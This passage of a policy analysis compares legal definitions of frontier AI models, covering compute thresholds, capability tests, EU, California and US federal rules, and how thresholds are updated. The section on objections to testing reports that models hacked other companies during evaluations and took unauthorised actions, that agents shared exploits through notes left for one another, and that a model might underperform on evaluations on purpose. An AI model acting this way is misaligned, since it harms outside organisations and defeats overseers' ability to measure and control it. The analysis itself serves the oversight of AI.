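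Nolan found that smaller companies developing open-weight models did not know whether they could submit their models, and some feared losing customers to closed models that the government appeared to have approved. In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

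Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, and attackers might learn which methods work. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that technical details should stay classified but thinks the government should publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence. American export controls have long worked this way, with public limits on encryption strength and processor speed. De Mooy would add a public compute or capability screen that officials would update, so that developers could predict before the end of a training run whether a review was coming, instead of having to ask, as they do under the current framework.

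### Objections to testing

Test results come too late for a developer to use them to decide how much security it needs when training begins. Regulators could test early versions during training or extrapolate from smaller models, and the order lets developers ask about unfinished models. But the officials who briefed companies in August preferred models that were nearly ready for launch.

A model can also cause harm before its release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Nolan relays an account by OpenAI's security researchers, who traced the incident to early May. Autonomous agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another. They used the notes to share partial exploits and divide up the work. A review in the 30 days before release would have come too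 late to prevent this. If the training run was large enough, a compute threshold that applied from the start of training would at least have brought the developer under supervision earlier.

Testing for dangerous abilities carries risks that counting FLOP does not. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained unintended internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation because an outside testing company had set up the evaluation wrongly. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations during its own cyber evaluations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. Better isolation would reduce the danger, but a definition that requires many such tests needs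 testers who can run them safely.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI found that most benchmarks saturate too quickly for researchers to study long-term trends. On MMLU-Pro, for example, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%, by the equation fitted to the 809 models, but would raise GPT-4.5's 84.6% only to about 92%. A legal threshold near the top of a test would separate models by a few questions. Epoch combines many benchmarks statistically into one scale, so that new tests can replace old ones. A regulator could do the same, but it would need to keep writing harder tests, and companies would have more reason to dispute a score from a statistical model.

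A single scale also hides differences between abilities. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index in September 2026, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, 167 to 164. Which model is most capable therefore depends on the test. The American order uses cyber abilities as its measure, which is sensible for a security review but would be too narrow for a general definition of the frontier.

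The same model can get different scores on the same test, depending on how it is run. A reasoning model usually does better when it has more time to think, and an agent does better with good tools. If the NSA tests a model at a low setting, a user who pays for more computation may get abilities that the test missed. Testers have to choose how much computation to allow for each attempt, and that choice can determine whether a model is covered. Capability tests therefore still have a smaller version of the compute problem they were supposed to solve.

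A model that can tell an evaluation from ordinary use might also do worse on purpose, even if its developer never intended it to. This error mostly makes models look less capable than they are, because a model can hide a skill it has but can't break into a well-designed test system without the skill to do so. A high score is therefore strong evidence that a model is dangerous, while a low score is much weaker evidence that it is safe. A regulator that relies on tests still needs some other reason to re-examine a model with a low score, and an unusually large training run is an obvious one.

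## Applying and updating a rule in practice

A rule can select the right models and still fail in practice. Developers need to know in time whether it covers them and what they have to count. Some developers will try to stay just outside it, and somebody has to keep it up to date.

### When a developer can know

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model's training compute passing 1e25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. In practice, the provider usually has to do this before training, because the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins.

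Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model using 2.3e25 FLOP from April to August and to release it in October. Its notification is due by 15 March. The table shows when the company could be sure of its status under different rules.

| Rule | When the company knows |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the previous calendar year | Early January |
| Fixed compute threshold | 1 March |
| Capability test | August or September, after training |
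| Running top ten | October, if rivals have published their compute |

A regulator can apply the revenue test earliest because it doesn't depend on the model, but for the same reason can't use it to identify which training run to watch. The fixed threshold works best for duties that start with training, such as protecting the model from theft.

The notification has to give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate, which may be off by up to 30%. A company that expects to use 8e24 FLOP could therefore end up above the threshold, at 1.04e25, with an acceptable estimate. For this reason, the Commission wants companies below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also propose that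 developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. They want more clarity about how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. The guidelines only say "reasonably likely", which is little help to a company that plans a run of 9e24 FLOP and may extend it.

A provider can use the notification to argue that its model doesn't belong among the most advanced. If the model isn't finished, the provider can use forecast benchmark scores as evidence. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Promising good safeguards doesn't strengthen the argument, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block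 market access*.

### What counts as training compute

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." by the developer. It doesn't mention synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model generates.

The European Commission's general principle for the 1e25 threshold is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly available, even data the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute for safety tests, failed experiments, training a larger "parent" model for distillation, and training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. For the lower threshold of 1e23,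 providers count only compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

These differences can decide whether a law covers a model. The example below uses invented figures for one developer, in units of 1e25 FLOP.

| Activity | Compute | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 7.0 | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 | counts | counts |
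| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 | unclear | counts |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 | unclear | excluded |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | not mentioned | excluded |

The EU total is 1.06e26 FLOP, far above the European threshold. In California, the three items that clearly count add up to 9.1e25 FLOP, just below the state's threshold. The statute doesn't make clear whether generating the synthetic data is part of the original training run. If it is, the model exceeds the threshold.

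Suppose a second company trains this model further, using 4e25 FLOP. Under the EU's one-third rule for modified models, the threshold is a third of the original's 1.06e26 FLOP, or about 3.5e25, so the second company becomes a provider. The Commission presumes that the modified model, like the original, poses systemic risk. The second company also has to notify the Commission, but its technical documentation only needs to cover the changes.

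If the first developer keeps its compute secret and the second can't estimate it, the Commission uses the 1e25 threshold in place of the unknown figure. The cutoff for the modification then falls to 3.3e24 FLOP, about a tenth of what it would have been, so the first developer's secrecy can create duties for the second. The Commission chose a relative cutoff because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute with a larger model, and it accepts that few modifications may reach the cutoff today.

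SB 53 would probably not make the second company a frontier developer. Its definition requires that the company itself "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, and 4e25 operations is well short of the 1e26 threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate test for this case. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the bill would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3e25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

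Unclear counting rules affect rankings most, because every company has to count in the same way. A rival's model trained with 1e26 FLOP could rank above or below the hypothetical model, depending on how synthetic data is treated. Unclear counting affects a spending test least, because companies already keep accounts. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts AI spending when a company pays or incurs it, whether the company records it all at once or spreads it over several years. AI spending still has to be separated from other spending, but a company close to $1 billion can start from its own ledger.

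### Staying just outside the line

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. *Legal Considerations* cites Goodhart's Law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The prospect of a weaker model strongly deters a company well above the threshold from cutting compute to get under it, but has little effect on a company close to it. According to an equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to 809 models, halving a run of 2e26 FLOP would lower a benchmark score of 50% to about 44%, while trimming a run from 1.1e26 to 9.9e25 would lower it by about one point.

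In their comments to California's working group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) still consider training compute difficult to circumvent. They point out that developers usually differ by orders of magnitude, so most will know which side of a threshold they are on. They see derived and distilled models as the main difficulty. They suggest dropping duplicate paperwork for models that closely resemble one another, but extending rules against specific risks to derived models as well.

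The EU guidelines address developers who split up a training run. The European Commission treats all later training by the same provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, so renaming an updated version doesn't restart the compute count. If a developer builds on existing weights or merges several models, the compute used to train those weights also counts. Distillation remains a gap because the parent model's compute doesn't count.

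Rules based on company size need a different safeguard, since a group could divide its revenue or spending among subsidiaries. SB 53 adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Three affiliated companies with $200 million each in revenue would together exceed the $500 million threshold for large developers. The law does not count the revenue of an investor that has a minority stake and no control, even if that investor supplies most of the developer's chips.

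The FRONTIER Act adds up both revenue and AI spending across affiliates. But the U.S. House text defines an affiliate only in terms of control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake. California's wording, which covers both direct and indirect control, would fix it.

A spending test is the hardest to avoid if it properly includes affiliates, because a company would have to shrink its whole AI programme. A company can much more easily avoid a compute threshold by trimming one training run, or a ranking by waiting for rivals to release larger models. Arnold and Bernardo still prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to tests of company size, mainly because compute is measurable, verifiable and related to a model's risk.

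### Who can change the number

By December 2026, neither the EU nor California had changed its compute threshold.

The European Union has the simplest written procedure. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes adjustment as mandatory when necessary, but neither text sets a date. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September and wanted to keep the threshold out of its wider effort to simplify digital law. The following April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026 with that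 summer's amendments to the Act, still gives the threshold as 1e25.

The European Commission raised its threshold for general-purpose models from 1e22 FLOP in the draft guidelines to 1e23 in the final version. It explained that several reference models below 1e23 came from academic and non-profit research groups, and it decided these models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The Commission could make the change about eight weeks after the consultation ended because guidelines aren't binding law.

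The Commission can also narrow the 1e25 rule in practice without changing it. It doesn't fix the level of ability that counts as "most advanced", and when a provider contests its status, the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model slightly above the threshold may therefore have a better chance of exemption as years pass. This helps providers that have the lawyers and test results to argue their case, but each provider has to do so separately.

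California's Department of Technology has to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. It can't change them itself, so even an uncontroversial update needs a new law. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold itself from 2027. Arnold and Bernardo wrote that the bill's final draft had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation, but the text reproduced in *Legal Considerations* gives the agency this power.

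The FRONTIER Act would require an under secretary of commerce to set thresholds that cover the models and developers posing catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the under secretary could not lower one.

American export controls show what can happen when updates fall behind. In the 1990s, they defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

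### Legal limits on American agencies

An American agency normally has to publish a proposed change, invite comments, respond to them and issue a final rule. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, cite agency estimates that this takes between six months and more than four years. The Department of Transportation's average is 1.5 years. The FRONTIER Act would require another 180 days before a new threshold took effect, so at that department's pace a change would take two years. If the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, they would be 25 times as large after those two years. A White House review of economically important rules can add several months.

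Agencies can skip some rulemaking steps for good cause. Van Arsdale and Frazier give the example of an agency that for decades set weekly limits on the volume of certain farm products because it couldn't predict the market and the weather a month ahead. A regulator that wanted to publish a new frontier threshold every quarter could make a similar argument. It would be safer for Congress to write a faster procedure into the statute.

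The agency also needs authority from Congress to define the term. Under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a dispute over small electric motors. In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motor" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small, but in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today a court would be more likely to choose the reading it found most convincing.

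Congress can avoid this problem by expressly telling an agency to define "frontier model". But if Congress only lets the agency update a number, the agency may be unable to replace the measure itself when it goes out of date. The FRONTIER Act has this weakness because it lets the agency raise the compute threshold but not switch to capability tests.

A broad grant of power carries a different risk. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical agency that has licensed models by compute for ten years when someone invents a cheap way to build very capable ones. If the agency added a capability test to cover them, a court might decide that Congress had not clearly authorised it.

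The nondelegation doctrine is currently less of an obstacle. It requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both in 1935. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to cover what poses catastrophic risk would probably meet this test. Some commentators expect the Court to tighten the test, which would favour laws with more detailed guidance.

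Arnold and Bernardo recommend a purpose clause that limits which models future updates can cover, for example to those that are the most advanced to date in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. They also want reviews at predictable intervals and an agency with enough expertise to carry them out. These measures should reassure companies that fear sudden changes and legislators who fear that the agency will expand its authority.

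A frontier-connected threshold needs the least updating. Once a statute had fixed the fraction, the agency would only have to collect figures and calculate the threshold, which would leave little discretion for anyone to challenge. This makes it the most practical option if the purpose is to follow the leading models. If the purpose is to cover a particular dangerous ability, the threshold will rise while the compute needed for that ability falls, and no updating procedure can fix that.

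### Combining rules

Adding a second test to a definition broadens it if the tests are joined by "or" and narrows it if they are joined by "and". Versions of SB 1047 used each approach. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 1e26 operations or likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have covered efficient models that used less compute, down to about 8e24 FLOP by 2026 if the compute needed for a given ability falls 3.5x a year. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and an agency that published the equivalent compute for each year without express authority to do so could have been sued. The final version instead required both more than 1e26 operations and a cost above $100 million, which exempted models that cost less but still left out efficient models trained with less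 compute.

A fixed floor with a moving upper tier would suit a law that has both light and heavy duties. Of the 15 models compared earlier, 12 from eight developers are above a floor set at the EU's 1e25 FLOP. If the upper tier started at one tenth of the largest run, its threshold after Grok 4 would be 5e25. Only five models, from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, reach that threshold, and one of them (Claude Sonnet 4) is exactly on it. Only basic duties, such as reporting incidents, would apply to the other seven. With the American floor of 1e26, the upper tier's threshold would start below the floor and have no effect until somebody trained a model with more than 1e27 FLOP.

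The Commission could run such a system fairly easily, because providers of models above 1e25 FLOP already have to report their compute. But publishing the upper threshold would reveal the size of the largest run, unless the Commission rounded it. A company could also lose its heavier duties because a rival trained a model with more compute. ICFG, a European think tank, proposes a third tier with its own higher compute threshold and duties that apply during training. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions that the Commission could introduce additional thresholds, but a tier with new duties would probably need new legislation.

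Heim and Koessler recommend following a compute filter with tests, as do Arnold and Bernardo. This would let harmless models leave the regime early. For the EU, another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes testing models on a varied set of benchmarks and combining the scores with principal components analysis to identify the most capable models. This statistical method condenses many related scores into a few.

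Testing takes money and staff, and it doesn't help with models below the filter. An American agency can adopt an outside technical standard in a regulation, but Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that it has to name a particular version. It would therefore have to amend its rule each time the testers replaced an outdated benchmark. Congress can adopt future versions in advance, as it did when it defined "drug" by citing the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work on medicines.

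Models could also leave the category as regulators come to understand them. American chemicals law similarly requires a licence for any substance that isn't on an official list of known ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* considers a similar definition for AI, and Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that has been in use for months without adding to a particular risk. This would keep the number of frontier models small even under a fixed threshold. But the regulator would have to decide when it knew enough about each model, and months of safe use are weak evidence about a rare catastrophe. It would also have to reassess an exempt model whenever a developer gave it new tools or trained it further.
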